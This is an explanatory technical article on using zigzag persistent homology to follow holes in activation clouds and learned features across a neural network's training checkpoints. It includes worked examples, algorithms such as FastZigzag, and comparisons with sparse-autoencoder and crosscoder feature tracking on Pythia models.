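# Zigzag persistence for following a neural network's learned features across training checkpoints

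## What is being followed through training, and why use a zigzag?

Zigzag persistence is a method from topological data analysis, which studies the shape of data sets. It takes a sequence of shapes, each of which may have gained some parts and lost others since the one before, and records where in the sequence each hole appears and disappears. *Zigzag Persistence* (Carlsson and de Silva, 2008) sets out the theory. One proposed use is to study a neural network during training by turning the internal activity of each copy saved along the way into a shape, then tracking when structure forms and breaks up.

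### Checkpoints, activations and learned features

Training makes many small adjustments to a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. When a checkpoint processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activation vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

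Checkpoints are only comparable on the same inputs, so every checkpoint receives the same fixed list of inputs, called the probe set. With N inputs, one layer of one checkpoint produces N points, which together form an activation cloud. Because each input has a point in every cloud, however far training has moved it, the clouds can be compared piece by piece.

A learned feature is something the network represents, such as the presence of a plural noun. It is usually represented as a direction in activation space. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a candidate learned feature.

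Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, do not agree on what "feature" means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions, SAE dictionary entries and components of circuits as current meanings. Topologists use the word differently. In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) use "topological features" to mean connected components, loops, voids and their higher-dimensional counterparts. Below, "learned feature" always means something a network represents, and "hole" means a component, loop or void of a shape.

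Learned features and holes can be related without matching one to one. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that Engels and colleagues found SAE features in language models that correspond to the days of the week or the months of the year and lie in a circular pattern, so several learned features make up one loop. A network can also learn a new direction along which its activations spread without forming a loop. We therefore can't count what a network has learned by counting holes.

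### From a cloud of points to a count of holes

A set of points has no loops on its own, so we need a rule for joining the points. Applying the rule produces a complex, which is a shape built from points, edges, filled triangles, filled tetrahedra and so on in higher dimensions. Whenever a piece belongs to the complex, its edges and corners do too.

Two rules for building a complex matter for activation clouds. The Vietoris–Rips rule fixes a distance d, joins every pair of points no farther apart than d, and fills every group whose members are all joined to one another. The nearest-neighbour rule fixes a number k, joins each point to its k closest points, and fills groups in the same way. One point can be among another's k closest without the reverse being true, so the rule must also specify whether one direction is enough to join them. If every distance in a cloud doubles, the Vietoris–Rips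 complex at a fixed d changes, perhaps drastically, while the nearest-neighbour complex stays the same. *Persistent Homology with k-nearest-neighbor Filtrations reveals Topological Convergence of PageRank* (2022) lists this kind of standardisation as a benefit of neighbour rules and treats the two constructions as complementary.

Homology uses algebra to count holes. In its simplest version, a loop is a set of edges in which every point is an endpoint of an even number of edges. A loop that outlines a patch of filled triangles does not enclose a hole, and two loops count as the same if together they outline such a patch. If Z₁ is the space of all loops and B₁ is the space of those that outline a patch, the first homology group is the quotient H₁ = Z₁/B₁. Its dimension, β₁ = dim Z₁ − dim B₁, is the first Betti number, which counts independent unfilled loops. The same construction gives β₀,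 the number of connected components, one dimension down and β₂, the number of enclosed voids, one dimension up. Three edges forming a triangle have β₁ = 1, and filling the triangle reduces β₁ to 0. A hollow sphere has one component, no unfilled loops and one void.

Betti numbers do not measure size. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two complexes of seven pieces each. One is a filled triangle (three points, three edges, one face), which is connected and has no loop. The other is a hollow triangle with a separate point beside it, which has two components and one loop.

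### Ten points near a circle

Choosing d is hard because too small a value leaves every point isolated and too large a value fills in every hole. Ordinary persistence avoids the choice by increasing d from zero and recording when components and holes appear and disappear.

With ten points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.618 apart, and points two, three, four and five steps apart are at distances 1.176, 1.618, 1.902 and 2. While d is below 0.618, there are ten components and no loops. At 0.618, ten edges join the points into a ring, leaving one component and one loop. More edges and triangles enter at 1.176 and 1.618, but the loop stays open because a triangle around the circle's centre needs sides that total ten steps, and three sides of at most three steps total only nine. At 1.902, edges of four steps enter, so triangles with sides of four, three and three steps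 can surround the centre, and the loop fills.

The barcode records all this. Ten bars for components start at 0; nine end at 0.618 and one never ends. A single bar for the loop runs from 0.618 to 1.902. If the points lie only roughly on the circle, the nine mergers happen at different distances, but the long loop bar remains. Liu and colleagues also use ten points near a circle, but with a slightly different filling rule, the Čech rule, which fills a group of points only when equal discs around them all share a point. They get the same pattern, in which nine components merge away, one remains, and one loop appears and later fills. The exact endpoints depend on the rule. Under the Čech rule, the loop in the evenly spaced example would last until the discs reach the centre, at a distance of 2 instead of 1.902.

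People usually read long bars as structure and short ones as noise. Carlsson and de Silva list other advantages of the method, including a fast algorithm and a guarantee that small changes in the input change the barcode only slightly. The homology at any single d has no such guarantee. They also say the method's "major limitation" is that the complexes must be nested, each containing the one before.

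### Why the complexes of a training run are not nested

Persistence can match a loop at one distance to the same loop at the next because of nesting. As d grows, edges are added but never removed. All the edges of a loop at d = 0.7 still exist at d = 0.8, so one can find the loop there and check whether anything has filled it.

When d is fixed and training advances instead, the complex can lose edges. If a loop at one checkpoint runs through the edge between inputs 3 and 17, and the network moves those inputs more than d apart by the next checkpoint, the edge disappears. The old complex is then not contained in the new one, and there is no obvious place in the new complex to look for the loop. Losing a single edge is enough to cause this, so ordinary persistence could be used along training only if no pair of inputs ever moved from within d to beyond it. The nearest-neighbour rule makes this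 worse, because each point lists exactly k neighbours, so each new neighbour replaces an old one. The edge to the replaced neighbour survives only if the rule accepts one-way neighbours and that neighbour still lists the point.

Work on learned features suggests that networks lose much of their early structure during training, so these losses shouldn't be smoothed away as a nuisance. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained SAEs at seven checkpoints of two small open language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and matched the learned features from each checkpoint to the next. They sorted the features present at step 1,000 by firing entropy, roughly a measure of how widely a feature is active. In the smaller model, 43% of the top quarter and 0.6% of the bottom quarter survived to the final step, 143,000. In the larger model,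 38% and 0.4% did. Even the top quarter appeared to lose more than half its features, though some of those disappearances may be failures of matching.

Learned features can also fade and come back. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) fitted one shared dictionary to three checkpoints of Pythia-1B, taken after 1, 4 and 286 billion words or word pieces of training text. They then measured how much each learned feature contributed to subject–verb agreement at each checkpoint. For a learned feature that responds to the word piece "man", the shares of its effect at the three checkpoints were 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. Another, which responds to compound nouns, had its whole effect at the middle checkpoint. These shares measure usefulness on only one family of tasks, so a learned feature with a share near zero might still be present in the activations.

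Neither study measured holes. The closest evidence of a hole that appears and then disappears is in *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, which examined a small image network. The network's first-layer weights looked roughly random after 100 training iterations, were concentrated around a circle by 200 and more strongly by 400, and began to lose the pattern after 500. This evidence comes from graphs of weights, drawn with a technique called Mapper, so it does not show whether activation clouds behave the same way. Liu and colleagues are appropriately careful not to overgeneralize. Forgetting in some models under some task orders is a reason to use a method that can handle loss, but it does not prove that every training run involves loss.

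### Why piling up the past does not help

A simple way to force nesting is to replace the complex at each checkpoint with the union of all complexes up to and including that one. Each historical union contains the previous one, so ordinary persistence applies. However, Liu and colleagues prove in a short proposition that a piece which has vanished then looks exactly like a piece which still exists.

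This can go badly wrong with just four inputs, a, b, c and d. In the table, a triangle is filled whenever all three of its edges are present.

| Checkpoint | Edges present | Loops now | Loops in the historical union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ab, bc, cd | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | ab, bc, cd, da | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | ab, bc, cd | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | ab, bc, cd, da, ac | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | ab, bc, cd, da | 1 | 0 |

At checkpoint 3, the union still contains a loop that is no longer in the network. At checkpoint 4, the diagonal ac splits the square into two filled triangles. The union never removes those triangles, so it does not show the loop that reopens at checkpoint 5. Because the union overcounts loops at checkpoint 3 and undercounts them at checkpoint 5, subtracting a constant would not correct its count, and the count cannot serve as an upper bound.

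The opposite shortcut is to compute the holes of each checkpoint separately and plot the counts. The counts are correct, but they don't show which holes are the same from one checkpoint to the next. If every checkpoint has one loop, the run may contain a single loop that lasts throughout or a new loop at every checkpoint. Carlsson and de Silva raise the same difficulty for repeated small samples from a large data set, where one hole found repeatedly is hard to tell from many holes each found once.

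*A differentiability framework for zigzag persistent homology via linear interpolation* (Ferrari, Bannwart and Biagetti, 2026) builds an artificial task around this ambiguity. Each example contains a figure-eight whose points switch on and off over 32 time steps so that one of its two loops is closed at any moment. The task is to tell whether the closed loop alternates slowly or rapidly, and a second figure-eight alternates at the opposite rate as a decoy. With the decoy removed, zigzag persistence solves the task but persistence computed frame by frame does not, because the number of loops never changes and the answer depends only on their continuity over time. The task is designed to favour zigzag persistence, so it shows that continuity can hold information that loop counts lack, but not whether it does so in a trained network.

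### From 2008 to the October 2026 proposal

In a 2010 journal paper, Carlsson and de Silva removed the nesting requirement by allowing the inclusions between neighbouring complexes to point in either direction. If neither of two neighbours contains the other, one inserts their union or intersection between them. A theorem from algebra guarantees that the whole sequence still breaks up into bars.

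Zigzag persistence was first applied to language models across layers rather than across training. Gardinazzi and colleagues took trained models, treated the layers as successive time steps, and tracked holes in nearest-neighbour complexes from one layer to the next. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) also goes layer by layer, but uses graphs of which words attend to which, to detect false statements in a model's output. Gardinazzi and colleagues suggested applying the method across training as future work. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues formalised this with definitions, proofs and a small example worked by hand, but used no data from any network. Nobody appears to have published a zigzag barcode computed over the checkpoints of a real training run.

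The main reason to do so is to detect phase changes, periods when what a network does, or how it represents its inputs, changes fast relative to the training before and after. The survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes detecting phase changes as a research topic. A zigzag barcode might mark a phase change as a checkpoint where many bars end and many others begin. Whether the barcode is worth computing depends on whether it changes clearly enough at phase changes to serve as a diagnostic, and whether it adds anything to simpler measurements. It also depends on whether activation clouds, with perhaps a few hundred points in a space of thousands of dimensions, meet the assumptions under which a bar reflects the shape of what the network represents and not just which inputs were in the probe set.

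## How is a zigzag barcode computed from checkpoints?

All the complexes in a training run share the same labelled points, one for each input in the probe set. The edge between inputs 3 and 17 at one checkpoint therefore counts as the same edge at the next, even if both activations have moved a long way. Once the edges are built, the computation uses only these labels, not the activations' coordinates.

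### From complexes to linear maps

Call the complexes at T checkpoints K₁, K₂, …, K_T. Two neighbours usually each have pieces that the other lacks, so a third complex, the bridge, has to link them. A union bridge contains every piece found in either neighbour:

K₁ → K₁∪K₂ ← K₂ → K₂∪K₃ ← K₃ → …

Each arrow is an inclusion and points from the smaller complex to the larger. An intersection bridge contains only the pieces that both neighbours have, which reverses every arrow:

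K₁ ← K₁∩K₂ → K₂ ← K₂∩K₃ → K₃ ← …

Liu and colleagues verify that both kinds of bridge are complexes. Any triangle in the union comes from one of the two neighbouring complexes, which also contains the triangle's edges. They place the bridge between checkpoints t and t+1 at position t+½, so T checkpoints give 2T − 1 positions.

The next step computes the homology of every complex in the sequence, bridges included. In arithmetic modulo 2, adding two loops cancels the edges they share, so the loops of a complex form a vector space, and so do its holes. Each inclusion then gives a linear map, which takes a hole in the smaller complex and looks up the same loop in the larger one. The loop may still surround a hole there. The larger complex may instead contain triangles that fill it, in which case the map sends it to zero. Or it may contain triangles that fill the gap between two loops, and then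 two separate holes become one. The resulting row of vector spaces and maps is a zigzag module:

H₁(K₁) → H₁(K₁∪K₂) ← H₁(K₂) → H₁(K₂∪K₃) ← H₁(K₃) → …

### Why the bars are well defined

The simplest zigzag module is the interval module I(b, d). It has a one-dimensional space at every position from b to d and zero everywhere else, and inside the interval every map is the identity. This is the algebraic form of a single bar. The interval decomposition theorem says that every finite-dimensional zigzag module V splits into such pieces,

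V ≅ I(b₁, d₁) ⊕ I(b₂, d₂) ⊕ … ⊕ I(b_N, d_N),

and that the list of intervals is unique apart from its order. Carlsson and de Silva took the existence of the splitting from a 1972 theorem by Peter Gabriel about diagrams of vector spaces, and its uniqueness from the Krull–Schmidt principle in algebra. Berkouk and Nyckees (2022), in *One Diamond to Rule Them All*, give an illustrated introduction.

Because the decomposition into bars is unique, the barcode depends only on the sequence of complexes. Two people who choose different bases for the same vector spaces will get the same bars. The theorem does not determine a particular loop for each bar, and several loops may represent the same bar equally well.

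The guarantee also depends on the spaces forming a single line. *Bipath Persistence as Zigzag Persistence* (Alonso and Liu, 2025) cites a classification by Aoki, Escolar and Tada, which shows that every module splits into intervals for only three shapes of finite ordered index set: ordinary persistence, zigzags, and two ordinary sequences that share their start and end. A grid with checkpoints along one side and the distance d along the other is not one of these shapes, so a researcher who wants bars over training has to fix d, or the number of neighbours k, first.

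When two checkpoints are connected through their union, one can read off the bars directly. Let f and g be the maps from H(K₁) and H(K₂), respectively, into H(K₁∪K₂). The kernel of a map (ker) is the set of elements it sends to zero, and its image (im) is the set of its outputs.

| Where the bar lies | Number of such bars |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1, bridge and checkpoint 2 | dim(im f ∩ im g) |
| Checkpoint 1 and bridge | dim(im f) − dim(im f ∩ im g) |
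| Bridge and checkpoint 2 | dim(im g) − dim(im f ∩ im g) |
| Checkpoint 1 only | dim(ker f) |
| Checkpoint 2 only | dim(ker g) |
| Bridge only | dim H(K₁∪K₂) − dim(im f + im g) |

### Two pairs that swap partners

In an example with four inputs a, b, c and d, the edges are ab and cd at checkpoint 1, and ac and bd at checkpoint 2. Both complexes have two components and no loop, so a plot of either count would be flat.

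The union's four edges form the square a–b–d–c–a. No triangle fills it because neither diagonal is present, so the union has one component and one loop. The map f sends both components of checkpoint 1 to the union's single component, so its image and kernel are each one-dimensional. The same is true of g for checkpoint 2. For components, the table then gives one bar through all three positions, one at checkpoint 1 only and one at checkpoint 2 only. Neither checkpoint has a loop, so the square gives a bar at the union only.

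The intersection has four separate points and no edges, and it maps to both checkpoints. The map to checkpoint 1 merges a with b and c with d, so modulo 2 its kernel is spanned by a+b and c+d. The kernel of the map to checkpoint 2 is spanned by a+c and b+d. The two kernels share one nonzero element, a+b+c+d, which vanishes at both checkpoints and gives a bar on the intersection alone. The element a+b vanishes at checkpoint 1 but survives at checkpoint 2, so it gives a bar that starts at the intersection. The element a+c survives at checkpoint 1 but vanishes at checkpoint 2, so its bar ends at the intersection. The remaining dimension survives at both checkpoints and gives the bar that lasts throughout.

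| | Union bridge | Intersection bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts throughout | component, 1 to 2 | component, 1 to 2 |
| Ends | component, 1 only | component, 1 to 1½ |
| Begins | component, 2 only | component, 1½ to 2 |
| On the bridge only | loop, at 1½ | component, at 1½ |

Under either bridge, one bar continues, one ends and one begins, but it would be wrong to identify the bar that ends with either ab or cd. Under the union bridge, it belongs to the sum of the two components, a class that records only that they are separate.

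### A loop that leaves and comes back

Suppose there are five inputs, a to e. Checkpoint 1 has the edges ab, bc, cd and da, which form the loop abcd. At checkpoint 2, input e replaces d, so the edges are ab, bc, ce and ea, and the loop is abce. Checkpoint 3 is identical to checkpoint 1. Each checkpoint has one loop.

Each union bridge contains six edges on five points and no filled triangle, so it has two independent loops, abcd and abce. The loop from checkpoint 1 and the loop from checkpoint 2 arrive in the first bridge as different elements, and the same happens in the second bridge. The module for loops has dimensions 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and splits into three bars:

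- abcd from 1 to 1½,
- abce from 1½ to 2½,
- abcd from 2½ to 3.

So each bar covers a single checkpoint. The zigzag barcode shows the replacement, which the loop count does not, but it gives the returning loop a new bar even though the loop has the same edges as before. This happens because two of abcd's edges are missing at checkpoint 2. To recognise the return, a researcher would have to keep the edges that represent each bar and compare them afterwards.

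A bar can continue after its loop loses edges, provided that filled triangles in the bridge span the difference between the old loop and the new one. Suppose checkpoint 1 also had the edges ce and de, so that the triangle cde was filled, and checkpoint 2 lost only cd and, with it, the triangle. The loop would then go from c to d through e. The old and new loops differ by the outline of the triangle, which is filled in the bridge, so a single bar would cover both checkpoints.

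The reverse can also happen, and it is easier to get wrong. Six points lie in two rows, a, b, c above f, e, d, and edges join them into two squares that share the edge be. Checkpoint 1 also has the diagonal ae, which fills the left square, and checkpoint 2 instead has the diagonal bd, which fills the right one. The barcode has two short bars, although the outline abcdef surrounds a hole at both checkpoints and looks like one persistent loop. The outline is equivalent to the right square at checkpoint 1 and to the left square at checkpoint 2, so the hole it surrounds has changed. Carlsson and de Silva warn about the algebraic version of this case. In ordinary persistence, a consistent chain of nonzero classes guarantees a bar at least as long as the chain, but in a zigzag the chain must also split off from the rest of the module.

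### How much does the choice of bridge matter?

Liu and colleagues define a transition class as a bar that lies only on a bridge, like the square in the four-point example. Such a bar comes from mixing the two checkpoints, so it isn't evidence of what either one contains. They call a bar bridge-sensitive if it continues differently depending on whether the bridge is the union or the intersection, and they advise against reading such a bar as the loss of a capability. When they compare zigzags with ordinary persistence, they list dependence on the bridge as the main limitation of zigzags.

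A theorem from 2008 removes most of this worry. The Strong Diamond Principle of Carlsson and de Silva matches every bar of the union zigzag with a bar of the intersection zigzag. Once the bridge positions are dropped, the two barcodes are identical. Two differences remain:

- **Half-steps.** A bar that ends on the bridge at t+½ under one scheme ends at checkpoint t under the other. A bar that starts on the bridge under one scheme starts at checkpoint t+1 under the other.
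- **Dimension.** A transition class moves by one dimension. A loop that exists only on the union corresponds to an extra component that exists only on the intersection.

Both appear in the four-point table. Someone who computes only loops will therefore find some transition classes under unions but miss their counterparts under intersections, even though the two schemes agree at every checkpoint.

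Ferrari and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the bridges, by turning each transition into a list of single additions and deletions. The sequence passes through the union if the additions come first and through the intersection if the deletions come first. They prove that the diagram on the original time steps does not depend on the order, apart from bars of zero length.

A bar could be bridge-sensitive at the level of checkpoints if the bridge is not a true union. The equality depends on the Mayer–Vietoris theorem, which relates the holes of two shapes to those of their union and intersection. *Parametrized Homology via Zigzag Persistence* (2016) notes that the theorem does not always apply. It applies to subcomplexes of one finite complex, but it may not apply if someone merges the two sets of edges and then fills every triangle whose edges are all present.

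In the five-point example, if checkpoint 2 also has the edge de, the merged edges outline the triangles cde and ade, each with edges from both checkpoints. Neither triangle belongs to either complex, so the true union leaves them empty, and the loops abcd and abce keep separate bars. Filling the triangles makes the two loops equivalent, so one bar covers both checkpoints. A researcher might want this, since d and e are close together at checkpoint 2, but it is a different construction, and the result no longer agrees with the intersection.

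Software can make this substitution without the user noticing. *Fast Computation of Zigzag Persistence* (Dey and Hou, 2022) tested a version of the topology library GUDHI that accepts only a list of edge additions and deletions and fills in the triangles itself. With that version, adding new edges before deleting old ones would produce the filled version of the union. Deleting first is safe, because a group of points is fully connected in the shared edges exactly when it is fully connected at both checkpoints.

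A report should give the main barcode at checkpoint positions only and list the transition classes separately, with their dimensions and the bridge used. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting both schemes as a sensitivity analysis. With true unions and intersections, the second computation is better understood as a test of the code, because if the two barcodes differ at any checkpoint, either there is a bug or someone has filled extra triangles. Agreement between the barcodes does not test sensitivity to d, k or the choice of inputs, which can all change the bars.

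Gardinazzi and colleagues, working with layers, used intersections as bridges and gave layers even numbers and bridges odd ones. The raw results alternated between layers and bridges, and they then merged the counts of bars whose endpoints differed only by a bridge. Anyone who does the same should state whether a bar's last number is the last position where the hole exists, as in Carlsson and de Silva, or the first where it is gone, as in most work on ordinary persistence. Confusing the two can shift every ending by one position.

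### The incremental method

Programs break the zigzag into steps that each add or delete one simplex, such as an edge or a triangle. An edge must be added after its endpoints and deleted before them, and the same goes for triangles and their edges. The sequence usually starts and ends with the empty complex. Let m be the total number of additions and deletions, and n the size of the largest complex in the sequence.

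Single steps are easy to track because each one either starts or ends exactly one bar. Adding an edge between two components merges them and ends a bar, while adding an edge within a component creates a loop and starts one. Deleting an edge either splits a component, which starts a bar, or breaks a loop, which ends one.

*Zigzag Persistent Homology and Real-valued Functions* (Carlsson, de Silva and Morozov, 2009) gave the first algorithm for such sequences. The algorithm processes the steps from left to right. It keeps an ordered list of homology classes, which form a basis for the holes in the current complex, and records where each class's bar began. Ordinary persistence orders the classes by age, so when two components merge, the younger one's bar ends. A zigzag needs a different order, in which a class created by an addition goes to the end of the list and a class created by a deletion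 goes to the front. When an addition ends a bar, it ends the bar of whichever class involved is last in the list. A deletion ends the bar of whichever is first.

The running time grows at worst like m·n², and most later algorithms also take cubic time. *Zigzag Persistent Homology in Matrix Multiplication Time* (Milosavljevic, Morozov and Skraba, 2011) lowered the theoretical bound to roughly m^2.376, where 2.376 was the best known exponent for matrix multiplication at the time.

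### Turning a zigzag into ordinary persistence

Keeping a consistent basis is slow in practice, and ordinary persistence has much faster software. Dey and Hou's FastZigzag algorithm therefore converts the zigzag into an ordinary sequence in four steps.

1. **Copy.** Every time a piece returns after a deletion, treat it as a new piece. In the five-point example, cd and da enter twice, so each gets two copies. Two edges may now join the same pair of points, which an ordinary complex forbids, so the algorithm uses a looser kind of complex that allows it.
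2. **Sort.** Since no copy ever returns, move all additions to the front and all deletions to the back, without changing the order within each group. The complex now only grows and then only shrinks.
3. **Cone.** Add one extra point, ω. Go through the deletions in reverse order, and replace the deletion of each piece by the addition of a cone, the piece one dimension higher that joins it to ω. The complex now only grows.
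4. **Translate.** Compute the ordinary barcode and convert each bar back with a fixed rule, which takes constant time per bar.

With union bridges, the five-point example has 13 additions and 13 deletions if it starts and ends empty. The rewritten sequence has 27 additions: the 13 pieces, their 13 cones and ω. Rewriting an input of m steps takes time proportional to m, so almost all of the computing time goes to one run of ordinary persistence on a sequence of about the same length.

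The copying step handles the feature that makes zigzags hard, which is that deleted pieces can return. Dey and Hou (2021), in *On Association between Absolute and Relative Zigzag Persistence*, had already identified sequences with such returns as the cases that fundamentally separate zigzags from ordinary persistence. Copying leaves the bars unchanged, so it does not link a returning loop to its earlier appearance.

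Dey and Hou timed FastZigzag against GUDHI and against Dionysus 2, which implements the 2009 method. They used eleven inputs of five to six million steps on a desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The table shows four of the eleven inputs.

| Input | Average additions per piece | FastZigzag | Faster of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface mesh, nothing returns | 1.0 | 8.9 s | 2 h 3 min |
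| Random edge changes | 1.3 | 3 min 21 s | 45 min 47 s |
| Random edge changes | 7.3 | 30 min 25 s | 57 min 28 s |
| Sampled surface, growing and shrinking distance | 44.2 | 23.9 s | 36.9 s |

FastZigzag was the fastest in every test, by factors of 1.5 to 873. GUDHI could not read the mesh inputs, so the largest factor compares FastZigzag with Dionysus 2 alone. The advantage tends to shrink as pieces return more often, because the rewritten complex keeps every copy of them, while the other programs work on the smaller complexes present at each moment.

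The random edge changes resemble a training run most closely, since edges between inputs near the cutoff may appear and disappear from one checkpoint to the next. On the six inputs with random edge changes, the speed-up was between 1.9 and 13.7, and FastZigzag needed up to 11 gigabytes of memory, often more than its competitors.

### Finding the loops behind the bars

The barcode alone doesn't show which inputs form a loop. Because a loop can lose edges along a zigzag, a bar's representative is a sequence of loops, one for each position. *Updating zigzag representatives efficiently* (Dey, Hou and Morozov, 2026) gives the storage for each bar as up to order m·n, compared with order m in ordinary persistence.

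The method in *A Fast Algorithm for Computing Zigzag Representatives* (2024) extracts these sequences from the matrices that the rewritten computation already produces. For a hole of dimension p, it takes time of order p·m·log m plus the size of the output. A researcher could use it to see that the first and third bars of the five-point example are both the loop abcd.

Dey and colleagues also show how to update the results when the sequence changes. Swapping two neighbouring steps takes time of order m, and lengthening or shortening the sequence takes order m². During training, a new checkpoint usually changes many pieces and so needs many updates. By these worst-case bounds, starting again may be faster. *Discrete Morse Theory for Computing Zigzag Persistence* (2018) gives another method, which first reduces the complexes to smaller ones with the same holes. It can process additions and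 deletions as they arrive.

### Software and the size of the input

The FastZigzag code is public as fzz. Dionysus 2 takes as input the union of all the complexes and a list of when each simplex enters and leaves. BATS's *Template Class ZigzagFiltration* also stores entry and removal times. The Python module in teaspoon's *Fast Zigzag* prepares Vietoris–Rips complexes for fzz, but its documentation describes the input as points in the plane, so activation clouds would need separate preparation code.

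The amount of computation depends mainly on how many pieces the complex has and how often they change. The number of dimensions of the activations has little effect, because the program uses the activations only to calculate distances. Finding holes of dimension p requires pieces up to dimension p+1, so loops require triangles and voids require tetrahedra. With 500 inputs and a Vietoris–Rips distance large enough to join every pair, the complex has 124,750 edges, about 20.7 million triangles and about 2.6 billion tetrahedra.

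The nearest-neighbour rule keeps the numbers much lower. If an edge requires each of two inputs to be among the other's ten nearest, 500 inputs have at most 2,500 edges and 7,500 triangles. Even if every edge and triangle were replaced at each of 100 checkpoints, the whole zigzag would have about two million steps, fewer than in any of the 2022 tests. Choosing unions or intersections does not change that number, since each difference between neighbours still takes one addition or one deletion, although unions make the largest complex bigger. Computing time is therefore not a serious obstacle for loops among a few hundred inputs, but it becomes one for voids and higher-dimensional holes, for large Vietoris–Rips distances, and for the many repeated runs needed to test whether a barcode depends on the choice of inputs.

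## How are learned features tracked through training without topology?

Unlike the inputs in a probe set, learned features have no fixed labels that identify them from one checkpoint to the next. A unit (one entry in an SAE's dictionary) for plural nouns might be number 512 in an SAE trained at step 10,000 and number 9 in an SAE trained at step 40,000. It might also have split in two or be missing. Following learned features therefore requires a rule for when two units at different checkpoints count as the same, and the number of births and deaths depends heavily on that rule.

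### Matching separately trained autoencoders

The most direct method is to train a new SAE at every checkpoint and pair up the units afterwards. Stecher and colleagues did this for the seven checkpoints of their two Pythia models, in four layers of each model, starting with the untrained network at step 0. For an activation vector x, each SAE computes

x̂ = W_dec · TopK(W_enc · x + b_enc) + b_pre

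and training minimises the reconstruction error

L = ‖x − x̂‖².

The encoder W_enc gives every unit an activation, TopK sets all but the 32 largest to zero, and the decoder W_dec sums the remaining units' directions, each weighted by its activation. Many other SAEs do not fix the number of active units and instead add an L1 penalty, λ · Σ fᵢ, to the loss, where fᵢ is the activation of unit i. The choice between TopK and an L1 penalty matters for tracking.

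The team compared two units by recording their activations at the same 20,000 positions in a text and computing the correlation r between the two lists. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, the Hungarian algorithm found the one-to-one pairing of units with the largest total correlation. A pair counted as a match only if r ≥ 0.5, and a unit counted as alive only if it fired on at least 0.5% of the positions. The team treated a unit with no match at the previous checkpoint as newly born, a unit with no match at the next one as having died, and an unbroken chain of matches as the lifetime of one learned feature.

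Matching features by their firing patterns has an advantage over matching by their decoder directions, because the directions settle much later. At step 1,000, the longest-lived features already had firing patterns that resembled their final ones, but their decoder directions were little closer to their final directions than random ones would be. Matching by direction would probably have broken many of these chains.

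Births per training step fell about 40-fold over the first 1% of training and roughly another tenfold over the rest. The study has only two checkpoints in that first 1%, at steps 0 and 1,000, so it cannot show whether those early births came in a burst or steadily.

A learned feature counted as persistent if it was present at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M had 51 such features, 73% of which already existed at step 1,000, and Pythia-410M had 49, of which 59% did. Stecher and colleagues conclude that training fixes most of these features very early, and they point out that stricter definitions strengthen the pattern. But if a feature has to be present at all six checkpoints, the 37 that remain in Pythia-160M all existed at step 1,000 by definition, because step 1,000 is one of the six. Even the four-of-six rule excludes any feature that first appears after step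 40,000.

To test whether persistent features matter more than others, they switched off whole groups of units at once, across all four layers, and measured the rise in the model's prediction loss in nats. Units in one comparison group, like those in the persistent group, had firing patterns that contained those of many other units, but they lasted for fewer than four checkpoints. The other comparison group consisted of "leaves", which are units that contain no others, chosen to match the persistent group in layer and firing rate. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

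| Group switched off | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the smaller model, the intervals for persistent and non-persistent features overlap from 0.51 to 0.90, so these figures do not establish that persistence itself adds importance. In the larger model, the persistent group clearly has the highest measured importance, but the non-persistent group scores lower than the leaves, which were supposed to provide a baseline near zero. A unit's place in the hierarchy therefore doesn't predict its importance in any simple way.

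Oddly, the increase in loss in Pythia-160M also comes mainly from the persistent features that are hardest to interpret. Removing these 19 features, which include ones that respond to broken Unicode characters, raises the loss by 0.91 nats (0.06 to 2.55). Removing the other 32, which respond to things like sentence openings and word endings, raises it by 0.001 nats (−0.31 to 0.17).

### Fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints

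A crosscoder avoids the matching step. It is an SAE that reads the activations of several checkpoints on the same input, computes one shared list of unit activations f, and reconstructs each checkpoint c with a separate decoder:

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c · x_c + b), x̂_c = D_c · f + b_c

L = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ · Σ_c Σ_i f_i · ‖d_i,c‖

Here E_c and D_c are the encoder and decoder for checkpoint c, and d_i,c is the direction that D_c gives to unit i. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The last term makes it costly to keep a long d_i,c at a checkpoint where unit i does not help, so its length, the decoder norm, should shrink towards zero there. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is

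R_i = ‖d_i,2‖ / (‖d_i,1‖ + ‖d_i,2‖).

A value near 0 means the unit belongs to the earlier checkpoint, a value near 1 means it belongs to the later one, and 0.5 means it is equally strong in both.

Bayazit and colleagues fitted crosscoders with 16,384 units to pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia-1B and two other models of similar size, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. Because the relative norm covers every unit, whether or not a task uses it, they replaced the norms in the formula with a measure of how much removing the unit affects subject–verb agreement. The shares for the "man" feature come from this version of the formula. They chose checkpoints at which accuracy or activations had visibly changed. In Pythia-1B, for example, accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion word pieces of training text. A crosscoder fitted to checkpoints chosen this way can help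 explain a known change, but it can't be used to find when changes happen.

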